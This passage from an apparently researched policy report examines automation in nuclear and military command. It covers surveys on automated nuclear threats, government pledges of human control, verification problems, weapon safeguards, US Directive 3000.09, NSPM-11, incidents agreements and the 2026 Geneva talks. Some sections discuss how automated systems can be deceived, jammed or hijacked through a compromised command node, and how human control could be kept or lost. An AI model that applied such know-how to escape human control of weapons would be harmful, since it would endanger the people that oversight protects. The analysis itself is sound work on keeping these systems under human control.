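| Belief that Russia would carry out the threat | 12 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| Support for defying the threat | Lower | No significant difference | 9 points lower |
| Expected risk of an accidental launch | 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

Schwartz and Horowitz call the evidence that automation gives an advantage "somewhat inconsistent". The second public survey was a harder test because it left out a sentence saying that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. The MPs were more willing to back down from the automated threat, even though they put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% whether or not the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, or may have thought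 backing down would be easier to explain to voters.

The result could also be due to chance. Nine percentage points among 117 MPs is about ten people. Three independent comparisons at the usual 5% level would have a 14% chance of producing at least one significant result even if automation had no effect.

Even if the effects are real, they are too small to justify the risk of automation for most governments. In the first survey, 45% of the public still wanted to defy Russia after an explicit threat, so an invader could not be close to 95% sure of success. Russia may also be able to make credible threats without automation. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a report that US intelligence at one point put the chance of Russian nuclear use as high as 50% if Russia's lines in southern Ukraine collapsed.

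The surveys also found a backlash against explicit nuclear threats. Compared with the vague warning, these threats made the public see Russia as more dangerous, want higher military spending and become less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons. The automated threat did not provoke a significantly stronger backlash than the human one, though Schwartz and Horowitz point out that fear of Russia was already high and had little room to rise. A leader who had already decided to make an explicit nuclear threat would therefore provoke little extra backlash by automating it, at least among the British public.

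The experiments measured only how targets react. Nobody has tested whether leaders would give a machine this power over their own country's survival.

### What governments have promised

Despite these incentives, a growing number of states have promised to keep humans in control. The United States made the most detailed promise in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, pledging to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's nuclear decisions. Britain and France joined it in a similar pledge that August. Paul Dean, a State Department official, then asked China and Russia to make the same promise, as Thubron reports in *US seeks assurance from China and Russia*.

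China made a partial commitment to human control on 16 November 2024, when Xi Jinping and Joe Biden met in Lima and jointly affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear ..." (quoted in Saltini and Pan, *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, 2024). This wording does not mention the warnings and advice that lead up to the decision.

Other governments have followed with their own statements, which the Arms Control Association collects in *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. In February 2026 India said that nuclear decisions would "remain under human control". Russia told that year's review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that human judgment plays "a decisive role", while the Trump administration reaffirmed the American policy. Pakistan also supports the principle. Among the nuclear-armed states, only Israel and North Korea have made no such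 statement. Horowitz expects insecure states to be reluctant to rule out automatic launch, which fits North Korea's silence but not Pakistan's support.

The newest understanding is the least clear. After Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described their agreement to CNBC (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Faisal's *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (2026) quotes him more fully. Bessent said that humans should always take part in military decisions and that "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". SI stands for "super intelligence", the term the two leaders had agreed to use instead of AI, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

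Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. China's account, quoted in Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), said only that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

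Bessent's version is broader than the 2024 statement because it covers conventional weapons, but the word "major" could exclude the incidents most likely to start a flash war, such as a ship's automatic gun shooting down a single drone.

### What "human control" excludes

The promises sound alike but would permit different things. The table gives one reading of three of them.

| Arrangement | US posture review, 2022 | Biden and Xi, 2024 | Trump and Xi, 2026, as Bessent described it |
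|---|---|---|---|
| A machine launches when sensors report an attack | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| A machine carries out a response the president chose in peacetime | Excluded | Arguable | Probably excluded |
| A machine passes launch authority to an officer, who decides | Arguable | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
| AI filters the warnings that reach the president | Allowed if a human stays in the loop | Allowed | Allowed |
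| AI ranks the president's options | Allowed if a human stays in the loop | Allowed | Allowed |

Whether Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode would be acceptable depends on how a commitment is worded. They say that their system avoids giving AI decision-making authority, since the president would have made every decision beforehand. A government could use that argument to defend the system under the 2024 statement, but not easily under the 2022 review, because no human would take part in executing the decision. A US law for the 2025 fiscal year is narrower than the review. It calls for "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions, but does not extend that requirement to the information behind them.

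Governments disagree about what counts as a nuclear command system. Su and colleagues explain that the American definition includes situational awareness and planning, while in China the term refers mainly to software for command and control. A promise to keep humans in control of "nuclear command" would therefore cover an early-warning program in the United States but perhaps not in China. Russia objects to putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because, it argues, they have no clear legal definition.

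Some countries without nuclear weapons object to the principle for another reason. Their officials told SIPRI's researchers in private that a promise of human control might make it seem legitimate for humans to use nuclear weapons. When the United States sought wider support for its 2023 declaration on military AI, it dropped the sentence on human control of nuclear weapons.

None of the pledges rules out the situation that worried Shanahan, in which a human makes the final decision after software has shaped everything they know. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient. Saltini and Pan are harsher, warning that without agreed benchmarks such promises offer "little more than an illusion of safety". That seems too dismissive, because a promise that rules out only a fully automatic launch still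 rules out the most dangerous arrangement in the table.

### Could anyone check?

International limits on automating nuclear launch decisions would be hard to verify. Satellite images can be used to count missile silos, but not to tell whether the software connected to them is in manual or automatic mode. Inspectors who examined the software could not know which version was running the next day. A government would also be reluctant to show them the code, because it might reveal how to blind or deceive the country's warning system. Herbert Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, stresses the difficulty of verification and recommends that countries also manage the risks through limits they impose on themselves.

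Perimeter suggests that human control over nuclear launches would be hard to verify. More than three decades after the Soviet Union collapsed, and despite interviews with people who knew its nuclear forces, specialists still disagree about whether an officer in a bunker made the final launch decision. Outsiders are unlikely to learn more about a system that a government is hiding today. Inspectors could usefully confirm that crews still staff the launch sites and that someone has to turn a physical key. But they could not rule out a second route for the launch order, and the key is a weak safeguard if the person who turns it believes whatever the screen shows.

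The same difficulty weakens an automated threat. The country making the threat has good reason to keep a hidden override. Unlike the people in the Estonia surveys, a real opponent could not be sure that the machine was in charge.

Pledges may restrain this kind of threat even if no one can verify them. A country could secretly automate its retaliation without being caught breaking its promise, but to frighten an opponent it has to announce what it has done. Allies and neutral countries whose support it may need would then know it had broken its promise. China, Russia and the United States would all now face this problem, but North Korea has made no such pledge.

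## Safeguards in weapons, command systems and relations between rivals

Promises of human control over nuclear launches cover only one rare decision. Most of the dangers in a crisis arise earlier, at a radar station or aboard a drone. Proposed safeguards range from a timer in a weapon's software to a treaty. A safeguard against one danger may do nothing about another, or may make it worse. For example, waiting for a second radar to confirm a warning prevents some false alarms but may leave leaders too little time to decide.

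### Forces that can wait

The best protection against time pressure is a force that can survive an attack, because its owner can wait hours or days before deciding how to respond. Britain's nuclear force has consisted entirely of missile submarines since 1998. Each carries a sealed letter from the prime minister telling the commander what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The letters address the fear that led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter, but without using an algorithm. The commander would still have to infer from silence and radio checks that the government was gone.

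The main drawback is expense. The United States expects to pay more than $100 billion for 12 new missile submarines, and Pakistan and North Korea could not match that spending. Tunnels, decoys and spare command posts are cheaper, and Iran's surviving launchers suggest that these measures work reasonably well against conventional weapons.

A government can also give up launch on warning and retaliate only after warheads have exploded. Suppose starting a nuclear war by mistake would be 100 times as bad as losing the silo-based missiles in a real attack. Launching on warning would then make sense only if leaders were more than 99% sure the attack was real. A country with most of its weapons in silos might consider losing them half as bad as a mistaken war, which would lower the threshold to about 67%. Giving up launch on warning is therefore much easier for a country with submarines at sea.

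Chambers and colleagues still advise the United States to keep the option. It complicates an attack, since an enemy can't be sure the silos will still be full when its warheads arrive. A change of policy alone would also do little to reassure a rival, who could not see it. Storing warheads apart from their missiles is easier to see, but in a crisis the owner might hurry to put them back, and the rival could take this as preparation to attack.

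Requiring confirmation from different kinds of sensor protects against acting on a single fault. This safeguard helped crews dismiss the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, so it has a better record than most. However, it delays a decision until radars can detect the missile. The rule also needs to cover radars that stop working. Under Russia's standard procedures, described earlier, the destruction of the radars can substitute for confirmation. A conventional attack on a radar could then both remove the safeguard and supply the missing evidence of a nuclear attack.

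### Limits on area, duration and targets

Automated forces are easier to control if each weapon can do only a limited amount before someone checks it. Suppose a drone searches 100 square kilometres for an hour and meets 30 civilian trucks. If its software mistakes 1% of trucks for missile launchers, it will make an average of 0.3 mistaken attacks per mission. If the drone searches only 10 square kilometres for ten minutes, it should meet a sixtieth as many trucks, so the average falls to 0.005 even with the same software.

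Limits on targets work in a similar way. A navy could let its drones shoot at incoming missiles but not at the ship that launched them, or at uncrewed craft but not crewed ones. Some real targets will escape as a result, especially if the enemy learns what the limits are.

Another safeguard returns control to a human when an exchange passes a threshold. In the earlier model, where two forces each hit back 20% harder, they fire about 225 missiles over 21 moves. If one side never fires more than one missile at a time without human approval, the other side's replies stay at 1.2 missiles, and the total falls to about 23. The fighting continues but no longer grows, so officers have time to stop it. The side with the limit accepts a higher risk of losing the first exchange.

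A threshold works only if the people involved know what their machine will do next. Scharre recounts in *Army of None* how a Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 in 2003. Officers had kept the launchers on standby as a precaution. When a false missile track appeared, they ordered the launchers to be ready, apparently without intending to fire. But the battery was in automatic mode and fired at once.

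Designers also have to decide what a weapon does when it loses contact with its operator. An enemy can cut contact by jamming the link, and can then exploit whichever response the designers chose.

| Instruction when the link fails | Main benefit | How an enemy could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | The weapon cannot start a fight | Jam the link to clear a patrol from the area |
| Stay in place and hold fire | Surveillance continues | Jam the link, then destroy the weapon |
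| Shoot only at incoming missiles | The weapon can protect itself | Send cheap dummies until it runs out of ammunition |
| Continue the mission | Jamming does not defeat the weapon | Jam the link so that nobody can call off an attack |

In a standoff, returning to base is usually the safest choice, because cutting a patrol short matters less than starting a war. During a war, commanders would have good reason to choose differently.

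### Why nobody can halt a battle

A circuit breaker automatically stops activity that passes a set level. In the 2010 market crash, the Chicago exchange could stop all E-Mini trading for five seconds because every trade passed through its computers, and traders had to accept its rules to use the market. Two hostile navies have no shared system that can stop them both. The UN Security Council is the closest thing to a common authority, but it needs hours to meet, and five nuclear-armed states can each veto its decisions.

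Rivals would therefore have to stop themselves, and each would fear being the only one to do so. Suppose a navy's losses would be:

- 0 if both sides paused
- 10 if it fought on while its opponent paused
- 50 if both fought on
- 60 if it paused while its opponent fought on.

If *q* is the chance that the opponent will pause, pausing has an expected loss of 60(1 − *q*), while fighting on has an expected loss of 10*q* + 50(1 − *q*). Pausing is better only if *q* is above 50%.

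The rules of the pause can change this. If ships could still shoot down incoming missiles, a navy that paused alone might lose 51 instead of 60, and pausing would be better once *q* passed about 9%. But with the original figures, pausing would never be better if a navy could gain 10 by attacking an opponent that had paused.

A circuit breaker for weapons should therefore be short, leave defences running and cover forces that could gain little by firing freely for a few seconds. An opponent might still trigger it on purpose, for instance by launching a few cheap drones just before its reinforcements arrive. No rivals are known to have tried one, so there is no practical evidence that it would work.

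### Protecting sensors and data

The best defence against deception is to use different kinds of sensor and show the crew each sensor's reading separately. This costs more than installing two copies of the same sensor, and crews have to learn to interpret readings that disagree.

In adversarial testing, a team plays the enemy and tries to mislead the system with decoys, jamming or false data. If all 300 of the team's attempts fail, a standard statistical rule puts the system's failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence. But that rule assumes that future attempts will resemble the tests, and an enemy can keep looking for one trick that works and then repeat it. A more useful measure is how much time and money a skilled team needs to succeed for the first time. The tests should use real equipment, because many patterns that fooled software as digital images failed when they were printed and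 placed in front of a camera.

Adversarial testing also has a diplomatic drawback. An armed force that finds a weakness has to keep it secret until it can fix it, so it can't use the results to reassure a rival.

Checks on where data came from can stop false information before it reaches a classifier. A radar can use a secret key to calculate a short code from each message, and the command centre can repeat the calculation. If a hacker changes the message without knowing the key, the codes will not match. Each message can also carry the time and a label such as "live" or "exercise". Such a label might have prevented the 1979 false alarm, which came from a test scenario.

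These checks show that a message came from the right radar, but not that the radar saw a real missile, so a warning triggered by a good decoy would still pass them. A lost key or a faulty clock could also make the command centre reject a true warning, so crews need another way to reach the sensor station. The age of the data matters too, and a prominent date on the data behind the target could have helped at Minab, though officials in that case reportedly bypassed alerts that old intelligence needed rechecking.

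### Training and displays of uncertainty

In the flight simulations, training reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission, so armed forces need to practise with systems that miss real attacks as well as systems that raise false alarms. Operators could also record their own judgment before seeing the machine's, as the West Point cadets did. This takes a few extra seconds, so it is better suited to reviewing a target list than to responding to an incoming missile.

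Displaying a warning program's uncertainty can help operators decide when to check its output, but the percentage shown may not be the real chance of an attack. Suppose developers train a program on simulated data in which half of the cases are attacks, and it then reports a 90% chance that a real signal is an attack. This means that, in the training data, such a signal was nine times as common in attacks as in false alarms. If only 1 in 10,000 real cases is an attack, the true chance is about 0.09%. The nine-to-one ratio may still be correct, but the reported percentage is about 1,000 times too high because attacks were far more common in the training data than in reality.

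A better display would show that the signal is nine times as likely during an attack as otherwise, and let officers combine this with what they know about the crisis. Officers would need training in probability to use it. Developers can check ordinary false alarms against years of records, but no display can have a proven record on nuclear attacks. The evidence from the cadets is modestly encouraging, because they relied less on an adviser when they read that testing was unfinished.

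### Separating nuclear from conventional systems

Separating nuclear from conventional military systems reduces the risk that a limited conventional attack will look like the start of a nuclear war. If one satellite warns of nuclear missiles and another guides missile defences, an enemy can attack the second without disabling the first. The US Space Force has similarly planned to replace communications satellites that serve both nuclear and conventional forces with separate networks.

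Separate systems are expensive, and they help only if an enemy can tell them apart. A government may also prefer some overlap if it thinks fear of nuclear escalation will protect its satellites from attack. This is risky because the enemy may not know about the overlap or may attack anyway.

An armed force could give its targeting software a list of early-warning radars, nuclear command posts and suspected nuclear launchers that the software may not recommend as targets without a senior official's approval. Only a small share of targets would then need slow discussion. An opponent might place ordinary weapons next to a protected radar, and the list would miss any such site that intelligence analysts had misidentified. But this safeguard directly addresses inadvertent escalation, and a government can adopt it without its rival's agreement.

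### Limiting what one compromised node can command

Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, warns that replacing officers with obedient machines removes people who might question or refuse a bad order. A hacker, a plotter or a faulty program that controlled the top of the command network could then control a decisive share of the force.

Torges groups the safeguards by what they protect. Integrity of command means that forces act only on genuine orders, for instance by checking codes. Containment limits how many weapons one node can reach and avoids weaknesses shared by all nodes. Safeguards for soundness of command check the orders themselves, by requiring approval from more than one person or allowing subordinates to refuse illegal orders. Commanders have reason to want integrity and containment, which protect their own control, but they are more likely to resist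 soundness of command because it restricts them.

Containment makes a large-scale hijacking less likely, but it can make a small one more likely. Suppose one node controls 1,000 drones and has a 2% chance of being compromised. Dividing the drones among 20 independent nodes, each with 50 drones and the same 2% risk, makes it almost impossible for an attacker to gain control of most of them. But the chance that at least one node is compromised rises to 33%, and in a tense standoff, 50 hijacked drones could be enough to start a war.

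A force should restrict what each node can attack and require separate approval for the most sensitive targets. Running different software on different nodes would also help, because one flaw could otherwise expose every node to an attacker. This makes the force harder to maintain and slower to coordinate, which reduces the advantage that led commanders to automate it.

### What US Directive 3000.09 requires

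The best-known national rule on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which the Congressional Research Service traces to November 2012. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the version that took effect on 25 January 2023, includes these requirements:

- Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".
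- Developers must test weapons in realistic conditions, including against an enemy that adapts.
- A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that its commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator.
- Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the weapon's status and switch its functions on and off.
- Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the armed forces receive them.

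These rules include several of the safeguards already described, but they do not require a human to approve each attack. A Defense Department official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*), but this is true only if choosing to activate the weapon counts as being in the loop.

The directive also has exceptions. It does not cover cyber capabilities, although cyberattacks are among the most likely ways for automated forces to fight at machine speed. Automatic defences supervised by a crew, such as those protecting a ship from missiles, do not need the senior review. Breaking Defense reported after the 2023 revision that the deputy secretary of defense could waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need". It also quoted a Pentagon statement that no weapon had yet been required to undergo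 the review. There is little public evidence that the review has stopped a dangerous proposal, though it may have discouraged some.

Software that only recommends targets also falls largely outside the directive. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain from finding a target to attacking it as a weapon system, which would bring more decision-support systems under the rules. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions and points to disagreement about what "autonomous weapons" means.

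*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline was 3 September, but it is unclear whether a new version has taken effect, so the 2023 requirements may no longer apply in full.

NSPM-11 calls for AI systems that are reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It orders standard methods for testing military AI and a plan for a national test range, but it also tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, that he was concerned a rushed update could compress testing or weaken human judgment. An annual review could keep the rules up to date, but it also gives each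 administration a regular chance to loosen them.

Suppliers may have less power to add their own limits. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon adopted a policy requiring companies to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. The Pentagon then took coercive action against Anthropic, which had rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons. Under NSPM-11, no company may be able to disable or materially change an essential military system without government approval. This protects forces from a supplier's sudden decision in wartime, but makes the Pentagon's own rules more important.

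### An incidents agreement for uncrewed forces

Knowing their own country's rules doesn't help captains predict how a rival's drone will behave, but an agreement between the two countries could. One model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 after years of collisions and mock attacks between their warships. It requires ships to keep clear of each other, signal their intentions and avoid aiming weapons at the other side's ships in simulated attacks. Officers from the two navies also meet to discuss incidents. The agreement doesn't limit the number or type of ships, which helped make it acceptable to both navies.

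Serious incidents became less common after 1972, although relations between the two countries improved for other reasons too. The agreement did not end deliberate confrontation. In February 1988 two Soviet warships bumped two American ones that had entered Black Sea waters claimed by the Soviet Union. But the agreement gave both navies shared rules for judging a captain's behaviour and a regular way to complain about it.

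Horowitz and Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in 2021. Such an agreement could require an uncrewed vessel to signal that nobody is aboard, keep a minimum distance from other ships and avoid directing a targeting radar at them. It could also set out how the vessel will respond to a warning, which officer a rival can contact and who may pick up a drone. In December 2016 a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea, and China returned it five days later after a diplomatic dispute.

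Software might follow these rules more consistently than human captains. A government would also find it harder to blame a violation on one reckless officer. But if the minimum distance is published, a rival knows exactly how close it can come, and a warship could imitate a drone's signal. The agreement should therefore let commanders respond to repeated approaches even when each one stays just outside that distance.

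The United States and China have had non-binding rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft since 2014. Extending these rules to uncrewed craft would take little effort, and the two countries could test the extended rules during ordinary patrols. This is probably the most practical step for reducing accidents between their forces.

### Shared principles and a channel for incidents

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, and more than 50 states have since endorsed it. They agree to test military AI throughout its use, train people to avoid automation bias and oversee high-risk applications at a senior level. They also agree to include safeguards to detect and respond to unintended behaviour, for instance by switching a system off.

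The declaration is not legally binding and does not provide for inspections. China and Russia did not endorse it in its first years, so it does little to reassure the rivals most likely to face the United States in a nuclear crisis. It may still help allies use the same standards when their forces operate together.

Washington and Beijing took a more direct step after a summit in September 2026, agreeing to "establish a bilateral communication channel" for incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The American statement refers to the technology as "SI", while the Chinese one uses AI. The two governments also set up a dialogue on its risks and benefits, which would meet by November, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

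ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) also reports that the two governments agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. The memorandum could matter more than the AI channel if a drone collides with a ship, because naval officers may need to speak to each other before anyone knows whether AI was involved. The announcements do not define an AI incident, and the AI channel could deal mainly with civilian systems.

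Earlier channels show that this approach can help, but only if someone with authority answers. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship USS Liberty, President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to Moscow to explain that US aircraft heading towards the ship were only going to investigate. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

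The caller also has to be believable. Suppose a drone fires on a ship, and an accident and a deliberate attack seem equally likely. The government that owns the drone sends a message calling the shot an accident. If it would send that message after every accident and after 80% of deliberate attacks, the chance that the shot was an accident rises only from 50% to 56%. If the government also grounds every drone of the same type, and would do both after every accident but after only 10% of deliberate attacks, the chance rises to 91%. An agreement on the channel should therefore specify visible actions to accompany an explanation.

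In a 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference that could create a risk of nuclear war. Washington and Beijing could adopt a similar rule for suspected spoofing or a malfunctioning drone. Su and colleagues also suggest that nuclear-armed states identify which features of AI systems they find destabilising, and begin with goals they can achieve soon.

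### The UN talks of November 2026

Efforts to create binding rules for autonomous weapons have made much less progress. States discussed them in Geneva in November 2026 at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Midway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the conference decides by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement.

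Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a majority of states had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. During the final night, supporters offered an agreement with both binding and non-binding parts, then a text that left its legal force undecided. Russia reportedly still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". In the early hours of 21 November, the states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling what it would contain or whether it would be binding.

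Løvold clearly favours a treaty, but JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition. Talks can continue, but either country can keep blocking an agreement. Supporters could instead negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as states did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They would probably get stronger rules that way, but without some of the most powerful armed forces.

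Even a successful treaty might do less for crisis stability than its supporters hope. The drafts in Geneva focused on international humanitarian law, which protects civilians and limits how armies fight. Two drones could fire at each other over an empty sea without breaking that law and still start a war. Limits on where and how long weapons can operate would help protect civilians and keep crises stable, whereas a rule that only repeats existing law would add little.

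### Verifying restraint

Rivals can verify behaviour more easily than software. A ship's crew can see whether a drone kept the required distance, even if they know nothing about its program. If a navy's drones broke the distance rule in 5% of encounters, the other side would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation in 60 independent encounters. But that evidence would apply only to peacetime, because the owner could switch software during a crisis.

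Records could help explain an incident afterwards. Altmann and the physicist Mark Gubrud suggested in 2013 that each weapon keep a sealed record of what its sensors detected and what its operators ordered. The owner would keep the record secret but give an international body a hash, a short code calculated from the record. If inspectors later investigated an attack, they could recalculate the code to check that the record had not been altered, since any change would produce a different code.

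This method protects military secrets until there is a reason to inspect them. It can prove that nobody altered the record after handing over the code, but not that the original record was complete or true. It would also work too slowly to settle a crisis that lasted an hour. Its main benefit may be to discourage governments from lying about incidents, provided they agree to inspections in advance.

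Rules that neither side can verify may still be worth adopting if they benefit the side that follows them. A government gains from checking its own warning data whether or not its rival does the same. Verification matters most for rules that leave a country worse off if the other side cheats, such as a mutual pause in firing.

### Does restraint forfeit an advantage?

The main objection to these safeguards is that a less careful rival could win. NSPM-11 accuses America's competitors of using military AI with little regard for human oversight. A January strategy memorandum from the Department of War (2026), the Pentagon's new name, calls for "military AI dominance". The Congressional Research Service reports that some US defence leaders think the country may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. Torges wants stronger safeguards but shares some of this concern. He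 writes that once an enemy has automated its forces, matching them "can become a forced move".

The objection that human approval slows a response is serious during a battle but weaker during a standoff. Suppose a navy faces a rival for 30 days. With automatic fire, its ships have a 0.2% chance each day of shooting at something by mistake. Human approval halves that daily risk, which lowers the chance of at least one mistaken shot over the 30 days from 5.8% to 3.0%. But approval also delays the ships' fire, so if the rival launches a surprise attack, the chance of losing a ship rises from 10% to 15%.

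If the chance of such an attack during the month is 5%, requiring human approval adds only 0.25 percentage points to the risk of losing a ship. Human approval is then worthwhile unless losing a ship is more than about 11 times as bad as a mistaken shot. If an attack is certain, requiring approval adds five percentage points, and the navy would probably do better to let the defences fire automatically.

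Many other safeguards cause little delay in either situation. Authenticating data, protecting an enemy's nuclear warning radars from accidental targeting and training officers to notice a silent failure would also make a force more effective. Limits on area and duration have a bigger drawback, because they can let real targets escape. The drawback of ending launch on warning is bigger still for a country whose missiles are vulnerable.

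A government can therefore adopt many safeguards without waiting for its rival. It is much harder to persuade commanders to give up speed they think they need to survive. They are more likely to accept limits that apply only before fighting starts, but their rival has to believe the limits are in force, and both sides need to agree on when a standoff has become a battle.
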